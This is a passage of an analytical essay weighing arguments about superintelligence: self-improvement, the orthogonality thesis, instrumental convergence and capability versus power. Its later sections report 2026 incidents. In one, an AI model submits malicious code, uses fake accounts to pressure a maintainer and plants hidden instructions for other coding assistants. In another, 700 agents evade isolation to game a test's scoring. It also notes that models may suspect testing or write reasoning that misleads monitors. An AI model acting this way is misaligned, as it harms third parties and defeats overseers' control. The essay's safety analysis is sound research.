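James Fodor objects that Bostrom's argument relies on two different concepts of intelligence. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be good at designing AI because that is one of many things people do with their minds. Fodor thinks this step treats intelligence as a collection of distinct abilities, which leaves no single variable to put into Bostrom's equation. If intelligence is instead one quantity, like the score on an IQ test, the equation makes sense, but a machine could have a great deal of intelligence and still be bad at designing AI.

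He has found a real gap, but self-improvement doesn't require a single quantity. Let *x* be a system's skill at programming and *y* its skill at choosing experiments, and suppose each helps to improve the other:

d*x*/d*t* = *y* and d*y*/d*t* = *x*

If both start at 1, both grow as e^*t*, as the single quantity does with an exponent of 1. Chalmers similarly restated his argument without the word "intelligence". He argued that it is enough for some ability to increase the capacity to create systems with more of that ability, and for other important abilities to tend to increase along with it.

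Fodor replies that having several quantities makes the argument much weaker, and the example partly supports him. If nothing can improve *y*, it stays at 1 and *x* is only 1 + *t*, which is 6 after five years instead of 148. Every ability the research needs has to improve, and the process could stall at any one of them.

By repeatedly improving itself, a system could become superhuman at designing AI without getting any better at other tasks, such as persuading a parliament or running a factory. Its power would then depend on whether it could use that skill to build other systems that were good at those tasks.

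### Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim and that its proponents haven't given enough evidence for it. One reason he gives is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits, and notes that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only steady improvements in performance, as in computer chess.

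The chess example depends on the scale. Each 400 points on the usual rating scale multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady increase in rating is an exponential increase in the odds. The evidence about chips is stronger but also inconclusive. An eighteenfold increase in researchers over about four decades is growth of roughly 7 percent a year, and a company that can automate research could add researchers much faster than that by running more copies of a model. But it would need chips to run them, so the supply of chips may become the new bottleneck. Thorstad gives good reasons not to assume an exponent of 1 or more, but he doesn't show that the true exponent is lower. The best evidence on that will come from companies that already use AI to develop AI.

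### Evidence from AI companies

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some of the work. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

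The two statements are partly compatible. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, and Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own. The share of Google's code changes with about 75 percent AI involvement rose from 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, but about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Even so, it is hard to see how self-improvement could be a major factor without noticeably speeding up research. The October finding deserves more weight because it addresses that question directly. Kavukcuoglu was explaining why Google had released four models in five weeks, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

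The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR, an outside evaluator, had staff at the company for eleven weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the 1.9 figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

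METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that they were confident faster growth in computing power didn't explain it, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check how well it supports these conclusions.

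A company's output of code can greatly overstate how much faster its research is going. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Suppose coding used to take half of a research project's time. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the project takes 1/2 + 1/16, or 9/16, of the original time, so research goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, similarly warn that tests of what models can do may not reflect how much research companies have automated.

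Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away if one naively extends the trend. But a single doubling of speed isn't enough to estimate the exponent, because a very good new tool could double the pace of research once and leave it there. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes some observers who see AI research assistants this way, as an ordinary extension of existing software. With feedback, by contrast, each new model would speed up work on the next, so the pace would keep rising.

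AI systems are also much better at some parts of AI research than at others. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, gave 13 leading models 45 research tasks from ten areas of AI development. Each task begins with a method that already works, and the score is how much of the gap between that method and a perfect result the model closes. For instance, a model that raises accuracy from 11 to 74 percent closes 63 of the 89 points and scores 71 percent. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7 percent, but no model averaged more than 6.2 percent on pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model.

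A perfect result may be impossible on some of the tasks, so these scores don't show how the models compare with human researchers. The differences between tasks are more informative. Models made real progress on infrastructure and later stages of training, so they could speed up those parts while people still did most of the work on pre-training. Yi and Gosai also found that models often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or took shortcuts. If judgement about which experiments to run improves more slowly than programming, it could limit what the other abilities achieve.

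## Whether a highly intelligent system could have any goal

What an AI system does with its abilities depends partly on its goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a superintelligent system might have no goal except calculating digits of pi. Bostrom's thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. Critics reply that a system would need more than this skill to escape human control, and that this broader intelligence would lead it to question such a goal.

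### Two meanings in one argument

Müller and Cannon reduce the argument for catastrophic risk to two premises and a conclusion:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could end the human species.

They think the premise about control is true of general intelligence, the kind people have, and the premise about goals is true of instrumental intelligence. But if "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. General intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, but they argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because the orthogonality thesis would then cover only the instrumental part of a superintelligent mind.

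The argument would be valid if "intelligence" had one meaning throughout, so they try each meaning in turn. If it means general intelligence, they doubt that a highly intelligent system could have any goal, because people can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Someone raised to count grains of sand could still come to ask whether this was a good way to spend a life. A machine that surpassed people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

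If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the premise about control. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, plays far better than any person, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about anything beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has described a more worrying chess computer, which works out that to play as well as possible it should get more computing power, secure its electricity supply and stay switched on. Müller and Cannon point out that this machine considers what is relevant outside the "frame" of chess, which was very hard for early AI programs because of the frame problem. They regard this ability as a mark of general intelligence, and they see no reason why a system that has it would stop before asking whether its goal is worth pursuing.

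### A foot soldier, a general and a Go program

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders, and the soldier's problem stays much the same throughout the battle. A general has to keep working out what the problem is as the situation changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think a machine would need the general's kind of intelligence to threaten humanity.

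The example seems to help their opponents, though. The general changes her battle plans because she still wants to win the war. She revises an instrumental goal but has no reason in the example to revise her final one, and a general can be brilliant while fighting for a terrible cause.

Their other example is harder to answer. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo whose only goal is to win at Go. Those who fear such a system assume that some thoughts are accessible to it and others are not. Müller and Cannon list four accessible thoughts and ten inaccessible ones, including these:

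| Accessible | Not accessible |
| --- | --- |
| I can win by robbing a bank and bribing my opponent. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
| I cannot win if someone turns me off. | Some things are more important than my winning at Go. |
| Dominating the world would improve my chances. | World domination may cause suffering and violate rights. |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances. | Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. |

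They find the line between the columns arbitrary, because a system that understands people well enough to bribe them could presumably also understand why people disapprove of bribery.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

The mathematician Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the argument for catastrophic risk needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal, because people can, but he doesn't know how often it would. He mainly argues that reflection would rarely lead it to change the goal.

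A system needs a standard to judge whether a new goal is better than its current one. Suppose a system's goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible, and something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would almost always produce fewer, so it keeps its current goal. Greater intelligence would only make its paperclip estimates more accurate.

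The same reasoning can occasionally make a system give up its goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip system and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the system refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The system rewrites its goal because doing so results in the most paperclips.

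On this account, all intelligence is instrumental, including the ability to step outside a frame. Omohundro's chess computer, for example, considers its electricity supply because it needs power to play chess. Häggström says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't recognise a worthier goal and give up making paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would have had a different final goal all along, such as making paperclips until it found something better to do. This makes final goals stable almost by definition, but it doesn't show that the machines people build will have such goals. People often seem not to have them, and try one aim after another until something suits them. Häggström takes this as a sign of confusion about what they want,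 not of higher intelligence. Even if he is right about people, a system that learned largely from human writing might have goals that are just as unsettled. That would not necessarily make it safe, since its goals could change for the worse.

### Considering a moral claim and accepting it

Häggström answers the Go example by distinguishing two senses of "accessible". A claim is weakly accessible to a system that can consider whether the claim is true, and strongly accessible to a system that can also conclude it is true. A superintelligent system could consider anything people can, so every thought in the table is weakly accessible to it.

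Greater intelligence can make a claim *less* accessible in the strong sense. A small child might come to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, but an astronomer knows too much to do so. So if the Go system never concludes that killing all humans has negative utility, its intelligence may be the reason. Häggström argues that this conclusion would be false if "utility" means what the system itself values. The system values only games won, so killing everyone has zero utility if it leaves the number of wins unchanged.

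This answer is not enough on its own, because on that reading the claim is no longer about morality. Someone who says that killing everyone is bad doesn't mean that it would make a machine lose some games. Häggström therefore considers readings that don't depend on the system's goal. The claim might mean that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments, or that it reduces the total of pleasure minus suffering in the world. The Go system could easily work out that either is true, but it would still need a reason to act on this knowledge, just as someone can know exactly which foods a religion forbids without wanting to avoid them.

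### If moral truths could motivate machines

The reply would fail if morality were different from a diet in the right way. Häggström says that three controversial philosophical claims would all have to be true:

- **Moral realism:** there is an objectively true morality, which doesn't depend on anyone's goals.
- **Moral cognitivism**, as he uses the term: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
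- **Moral internalism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is must act on it.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, the paperclip system would discover that it should stop and would then stop. He admits that his answer to Lindenfors would then be somewhat circular, because it assumes a system can keep a final goal like making paperclips.

But his reply doesn't require moral realism to be false. It works if any one of the three claims is false. A moral realist who thinks people can know what is right and not care about it can accept the orthogonality thesis. Even a philosopher who thinks moral knowledge always provides some motivation can accept it, if another desire can outweigh that motivation.

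Müller and Cannon anticipate these ways of rescuing the argument and object to each. If no goal is objectively better than any other, they say, people who warn of human extinction can call it bad only by their own standards and can't discuss the matter with someone who disagrees. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is very sceptical of moral realism yet discusses ethics almost every day. As for a machine with moral insight but no moral motivation, Müller and Cannon ask whether such insight is possible, and whether a superintelligence without motivation could exist or would be dangerous. The question about insight is a good one, but a machine without *moral* motivation can still be motivated in other ways, just as the Go system is highly motivated to win.

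Even if all three claims are true, a very intelligent machine that became moral might not spare us. Bostrom considers the possibility that the right thing to do is to maximize pleasure. A machine that discovered this and acted on it would turn matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. He suggests a compromise that would leave the Milky Way to people and animals and use almost all the rest of the accessible universe for pleasure. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

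Since nobody can settle these questions now, Häggström recommends treating them as uncertain. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10 percent if moral truth had no influence on machines, and there is a 20 percent chance that moral truth would make them entirely safe. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 10, or 8 percent. On these assumptions, the possibility that moral truth would make machines safe lowers the estimated risk, but only someone certain that machines would discover the right morality, obey it and leave people alive could put the risk at zero.

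### Fodor's three concepts

James Fodor makes a broader version of the charge that the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence". He finds three concepts of it in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*:

- **Human abilities:** being able to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do.
- **A single quantity:** general mental effectiveness, measured on one scale as an IQ test tries to do.
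- **Means–ends skill:** being good at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

He then judges how likely each concept makes four outcomes that Bostrom's argument relies on. The "superpowers" are six abilities Bostrom expects a superintelligence to develop: strategy, hacking, technological research, economic production, manipulating people and improving its own intelligence.

| Outcome | Human abilities | Single quantity | Means–ends skill |
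| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All six superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals, such as paperclips | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes all four outcomes likely, so Fodor concludes that Bostrom's argument fails. He acknowledges that the entries are vague and subjective, and at least two of them seem too confident.

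Fodor argues that absurd goals are highly unlikely in a system with the full range of human abilities, because these include thinking about moral dilemmas, interpreting poetry and examining one's own desires. But a system that can examine a desire won't necessarily give it up. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, lists brilliant scientists and mathematicians with very different morals, from the humanitarian Charles Darwin to Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with homemade bombs. The list is good evidence that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but weaker evidence about absurd ones, because even Kaczynski's goals were recognisably human.

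The other doubtful entry is that means–ends skill is highly unlikely to lead to all six superpowers. Manipulating people largely consists of predicting how they will react to different words and choosing the words that get the desired reaction. A system that couldn't do this would be good at prediction and planning only in areas that don't involve people, so its skill would not be general. If the skill is general, it can support both the superpowers and strange goals. Whether it would lead to rapid self-improvement remains unclear, as Fodor says, because that depends on how hard AI research is, which no definition of intelligence can settle.

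### Understanding a wish and adopting it

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019) that worries about machines catastrophically misinterpreting human desires rest on "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence". According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she argued in a later podcast debate with the AI researcher Stuart Russell that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant by incomplete instructions. She argued that nobody should call a machine's intelligence superhuman if it burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a minor request, because it would lack common sense that even humans have.

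This is a strong objection to one kind of story about AI risk. In the Greek myth, King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and then can't eat. Russell named the danger of giving a machine an objective that leaves out something important after him. A machine that understood its users well and was trying to do what they wanted would not take such a wish literally. Current language models usually understand incomplete instructions, so it now seems less plausible than it did in 2019 that a machine would destroy the world through simple misunderstanding.

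But a system could understand what its developers want without wanting it too, just as a woman may know exactly what career her parents hoped she would choose and still prefer another. Developers give a system its goals largely through training. If they accidentally instil the wrong one, a more intelligent system would be better at recognising that they had wanted something else, but it would have a reason to correct the mistake only if it already cared about what they wanted.

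Mitchell could insist that a machine is not truly intelligent unless it also cares about what people want, and many people may use the word that way. The post about the debate suggests that she and Russell meant different things by intelligence. Russell seems to have meant an ability to influence the future in the service of many possible goals, while Mitchell seems to have meant something closer to being helpful. The orthogonality thesis is false under her definition, but the danger then comes from machines that are powerful without being intelligent in her sense, and her definition gives no reason to think such machines are impossible.

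### Which goals are possible

Armstrong's paper is about whether such machines could exist. Like Bostrom, he allows exceptions, such as a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. He therefore defends the restricted thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

Armstrong's simplest argument uses AIXI, the ideal agent from Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. AIXI pursues whatever earns it reward, so for almost any measurable goal, one can define a version that is rewarded for achieving it. Nobody could build AIXI, so Armstrong imagines giving it the task of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies that such a machine is possible must hold that even this designer would fail, and that a human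 society would also fail if it spent a million years and vast resources trying. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

He also bases an argument on oracles, hypothetical superintelligent systems that only answer questions, including questions about the effects of a particular action. Engineers could connect an oracle to a human-level AI with any goal. The AI would ask the oracle what each available action would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal, so the two together would amount to a superintelligent system with that goal. Therefore, if there is any goal a superintelligent system can't have, oracles can't exist.

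The argument assumes that an oracle would answer anyone who asked. Someone who believes that moral knowledge always motivates those who have it could reply that a superintelligent oracle would refuse to help an AI with terrible aims. At least in narrow areas, though, the ability to predict doesn't seem to come with moral motivation. For example, a program that forecasts the wind is as useful to the crew of a bomber as to the crew of a rescue helicopter.

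A defender of moral convergence might accept that such machines are possible but expect the ones people build to develop similar, decent goals as they become more intelligent. Armstrong replies that this would have to happen even if their designers knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it. For example, a criminal gang that wanted a superintelligent thief would have to fail every time. This is a good argument against inevitable convergence, but most developers are not trying to build a thief, and convergence might still be common among systems whose developers welcome it. Häggström suggests an intermediate possibility, in which a system's goals might develop over time towards one of several stable end points, so developers would have to start it off near a good one.

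### From possible goals to likely ones

None of these arguments shows that AI systems are likely to have bad goals. A baker could put almost any amount of salt in a loaf, but most loaves are edible because bakers choose how much to add. Similarly, estimating how likely an AI system is to have bad goals requires knowing how developers choose its goals and how reliably they can instill them.

Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong establishes that we can infer nothing about a system's goals from its intelligence. The word "orthogonal" may suggest this because it can mean "uncorrelated" in statistics. Armstrong says that actual designers will probably aim at a narrow range of goals, and that for them the orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning not to expect good goals to come automatically with intelligence.

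Developers train AI systems on human writing and on people's judgements of which responses are better, and hardly any developers want to cause a disaster. People sometimes argue that a system will almost certainly have a goal incompatible with human survival because nearly all possible goals are, but this would follow only if developers picked goals at random. Developers may still fail to instil the goals they intend. People can reward only the behaviour they notice, so training may favour systems that appear helpful over ones that are. Finding out how often this happens, and how serious the results are, requires studying training methods.

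The orthogonality thesis doesn't determine how likely a catastrophe is, and people who accept it give very different estimates. Häggström puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10 percent. MIRI puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments act aggressively. Their disagreement must come from something else, such as their beliefs about training and how people will respond.

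According to what Häggström calls the instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals lead to similar instrumental ones. In Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it has a reason to protect itself. A system would usually also have a reason to protect its final goal from change, just as the paperclip system won't choose to preserve ecosystems. This is one reason to worry about small mistakes in training, since a system left with a slightly wrong goal could have a reason to stop its developers from correcting it.

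The strength of this reason depends on the goal. If the robot already has a 99 percent chance of delivering one cup of coffee, disabling everyone who might switch it off could add at most one percentage point, and a failed attempt could lower the chance by much more. A system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible would always have more to gain. The thesis describes what would help a system achieve a lasting goal, but only studying the systems that developers train can establish whether they have such goals and pursue them so single-mindedly.

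### Moral judgement and conduct in a real system

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left the model's internet access on and that the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

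In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might have attacked them only because it took them for part of the exercise.

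*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. During a long task, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue in a simulation. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

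After about four additions, the model usually described the attack as harmful and out of scope in its answers, but it didn't attack any less often. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is close to the combination that Müller and Cannon doubted, moral insight without the motivation to act on it. The model could make the right moral judgement when asked, but that judgement didn't control its behaviour. Good answers to ethical questions are therefore poor evidence that a system will behave well during a long and difficult task. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where their answers described the attack as harmful.

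Newer models don't all behave better. A summary in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that GPT-6 Astra attempts such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. By contrast, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 produced no attacks for Järviniemi and colleagues to analyse, but they think this may be partly because it was more likely to suspect that its conduct was being tested.

The experiment doesn't show that Mythos 5 judged the attack to be harmful *while* it was attacking. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. That reasoning often came with a claim that the target was simulated, sometimes on very weak grounds. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although a human programmer who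 uses such assistants would have the same file. A philosopher who thinks that moral knowledge always motivates could say that the model had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it, as people sometimes do when absorbed in a task.

The size of the gap also depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models instead of six. The follow-up runs were simulations, so a model that concluded this was correct, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it suspected a simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

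In the July test, Mythos 5 was trying to complete the exercise its testers had set, though by means they would have forbidden, so this test did not reveal a strange final goal either. A much more intelligent system might be more consistent, either by bringing its conduct into line with its moral judgements or by finding better arguments that whatever it was doing was acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 may already have engaged in this sort of motivated reasoning. They warn that it could make misconduct harder to catch, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning would find a justification there.

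## Judging danger by power and specific capabilities

The researchers who investigated Mythos 5's attacks needed to know what the model could do, how often it did it, and whom it could reach through its internet connection. They didn't have to decide whether it was intelligent. Some writers think people should assess all AI risk this way. That would mean giving up a shortcut in the usual argument for catastrophic risk, the inference that a highly intelligent system would be powerful.

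### Brains and culture

The best-known evidence for that inference is human dominance over other animals, which Bostrom uses to open *Superintelligence*. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival depends more on our actions than on their own. He attributes this to our cleverer brains. A machine much cleverer than we are might have the same power over us.

Magnus Vinding, in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016), replies that a human brain achieves little by itself. He argues that people came to dominate the planet by cooperating and by using tools and knowledge accumulated over many generations. Much of the evidence for this view comes from *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. The book describes how the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food in 1861 in the Australian desert, where the Yandruwandha people lived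 well. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes of nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared correctly. The explorers then made their own nardoo flour but skipped some of the steps. They grew weaker while eating it, and Burke and Wills died. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Experiments with apes are consistent with this. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. Both got about 68 percent right on problems about space, quantities and causes. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got 74 percent right and the chimpanzees 36 percent.

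Henrich also offers a simple model. In a population of "geniuses", each person has a 10 percent chance of making a certain invention alone, and has one friend to learn from. In a population of "butterflies", each person has only a 0.1 percent chance but has ten friends. Anyone whose friend has the invention has a 50 percent chance of learning it from that friend. Once the share of geniuses with the invention, *p*, has settled down, it satisfies:

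*p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5*p*, so *p* ≈ 18 percent

For the butterflies, the equation is *p* = 1 − 0.999 × (1 − 0.5*p*)¹⁰, which gives about 99.9 percent. The butterflies end up with far better technology even though the geniuses are 100 times as inventive.

This weakens the inference from a clever brain to power, but something about human brains must make it possible to accumulate culture, since chimpanzees have lived in groups for millions of years without accumulating much. The comparison between geniuses and butterflies also offers limited reassurance about AI, because a language model begins with a large part of what people have written down, and copies of a model can pass a discovery to each other exactly. Machines could therefore be as inventive as the geniuses and better connected than the butterflies. They would still lack the knowledge people have never written down, and the factories,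 laws and bank accounts needed to put much of our knowledge to use.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this distinction central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have roughly the same brains as people 20,000 years ago but can change the planet's climate, so the difference in power must come from knowledge and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think "intelligence" is too vague to be useful in analysing risk and ask instead how a capable system could become powerful.

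Many people who worry about superintelligence assume that a capable enough system will become powerful whatever anyone does, so they try to ensure that it has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful. They recommend methods that engineers already use, such as audits, automatic cut-offs and giving each program only the access its task requires. Banks similarly limit their staff by requiring a second signature for large transfers, so even a brilliant clerk can't transfer ten million pounds alone.

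In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the company disabled both models for every customer within hours. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the models' abilities gave them no control over whether they stayed in service. The Noema article is more pessimistic and concludes that AI capability is advancing much faster than the institutions meant to govern it. The order tested only whether the company would obey, which is easier than stopping a system that is trying to keep running elsewhere.

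Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position for much stronger models. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

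Institutions slow down the uses of AI that need their approval, as clinical trials delay a new drug, but a criminal doesn't need approval to make a new poison or use a model to break into a hospital's computers. So slow adoption is weaker evidence about the worst harms than about economic growth. Kapoor and colleagues' answer is that societies should become more resilient, so that attacks do less damage whoever or whatever carries them out. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

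### How a capable system could gain power

The bank clerk has little power because the bank limits what one clerk can do. But people have good reasons to relax such limits for a capable AI system. An assistant that books travel is more useful if it can read its owner's email and pay by card, and one that repairs software is more useful if it can change the software without asking for approval. Each permission gives the system more power even if its abilities stay the same, and more capable systems tend to get more permissions.

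This could happen much faster than it did with earlier technologies. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that productivity rose across whole sectors of American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories began adopting electricity. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because opening an account is much easier than rebuilding a factory. But Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI system might speed up its own deployment.

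Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, a system may be dangerous without that ability. Most people who give an AI system access to their files do so because it helps them. A system can also work through people who don't know they are dealing with an AI, as Mythos 5 tried to do by creating fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

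Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further in *The Digital Gorilla* and treat some advanced AI systems as centres of power already. They think laws written for products or infrastructure cannot handle such systems. This view seems premature for systems that a company can quickly switch off. It would become more plausible if hospitals, banks and ministries relied on a system so heavily that switching it off would do serious harm, because the system would then have a kind of power that doesn't depend on any plan of its own.

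### Services without a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, instead of the single agent that people discussing superintelligence usually assume. One service might translate documents, another design circuits and another test the designs. The collection would be general because its services would include developing new ones. A customer with an unfamiliar problem could ask for a system to solve it, much as a company today can hire engineers to build a tool it lacks.

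Under this proposal, AI could also speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. Some services would suggest new training methods, others would run the experiments, and people could decide which results to use. No part of the process would need a lasting goal or an understanding of the whole process. For example, a translation service finishes its task when it has translated the document, so taking control of a power station would do little to help it.

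The main objection to Drexler's proposal is that people may prefer agents. A manager who can delegate a whole project to one system has less to do than one who must coordinate thirty services. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems that act and choose for themselves would also outperform ones that only give advice, partly because they can choose what information to gather. Companies have since worked hard on AI agents, so the proposal doesn't describe the main direction of the industry. It does show that general ability is separate from being a single agent with its own goal, although the argument for catastrophic risk usually combines the two.

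Another worry is that separate systems might work together against their users. Drexler thought developers could prevent this by training the systems differently, giving them different roles, and limiting what they could communicate.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) summarises what researchers from METR and Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI. About 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and together they pursued goals that none could have achieved alone. METR found that the agents had used an unauthorised message board and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

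Communication can greatly increase the chance that a group of agents works out how to carry out an attack. Suppose an attack takes three steps, and each agent has a 1 percent chance of working out any given step. An agent working alone has a one in a million chance of working out all three. Among 700 agents that never communicate, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.07 percent. If they share everything they find, only one agent needs to solve each step, and the group's chance of success is about 99.7 percent.

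In such a case, it is hard to say whether to call the agent, the group or the underlying model intelligent. Each agent could reason and act, but a test of one would have badly underestimated what the 700 could do together. The group was more capable, but its only shared memory was what its members wrote to each other. The model could also qualify, since developers can run any number of agents from it. For judging danger, this choice matters less than testing systems in the arrangement in which people will use them, including large groups. The arrangement also matters for stopping an attack, because switching off any one of the 700 agents would have changed very little.

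The break-in counts only partly against Drexler's hope of keeping systems apart. These agents came from one company and were taking part in the same evaluation, so they had similar training and aims. Whether systems with different makers and tasks would cooperate as readily is still an open question.

### Thresholds for particular abilities

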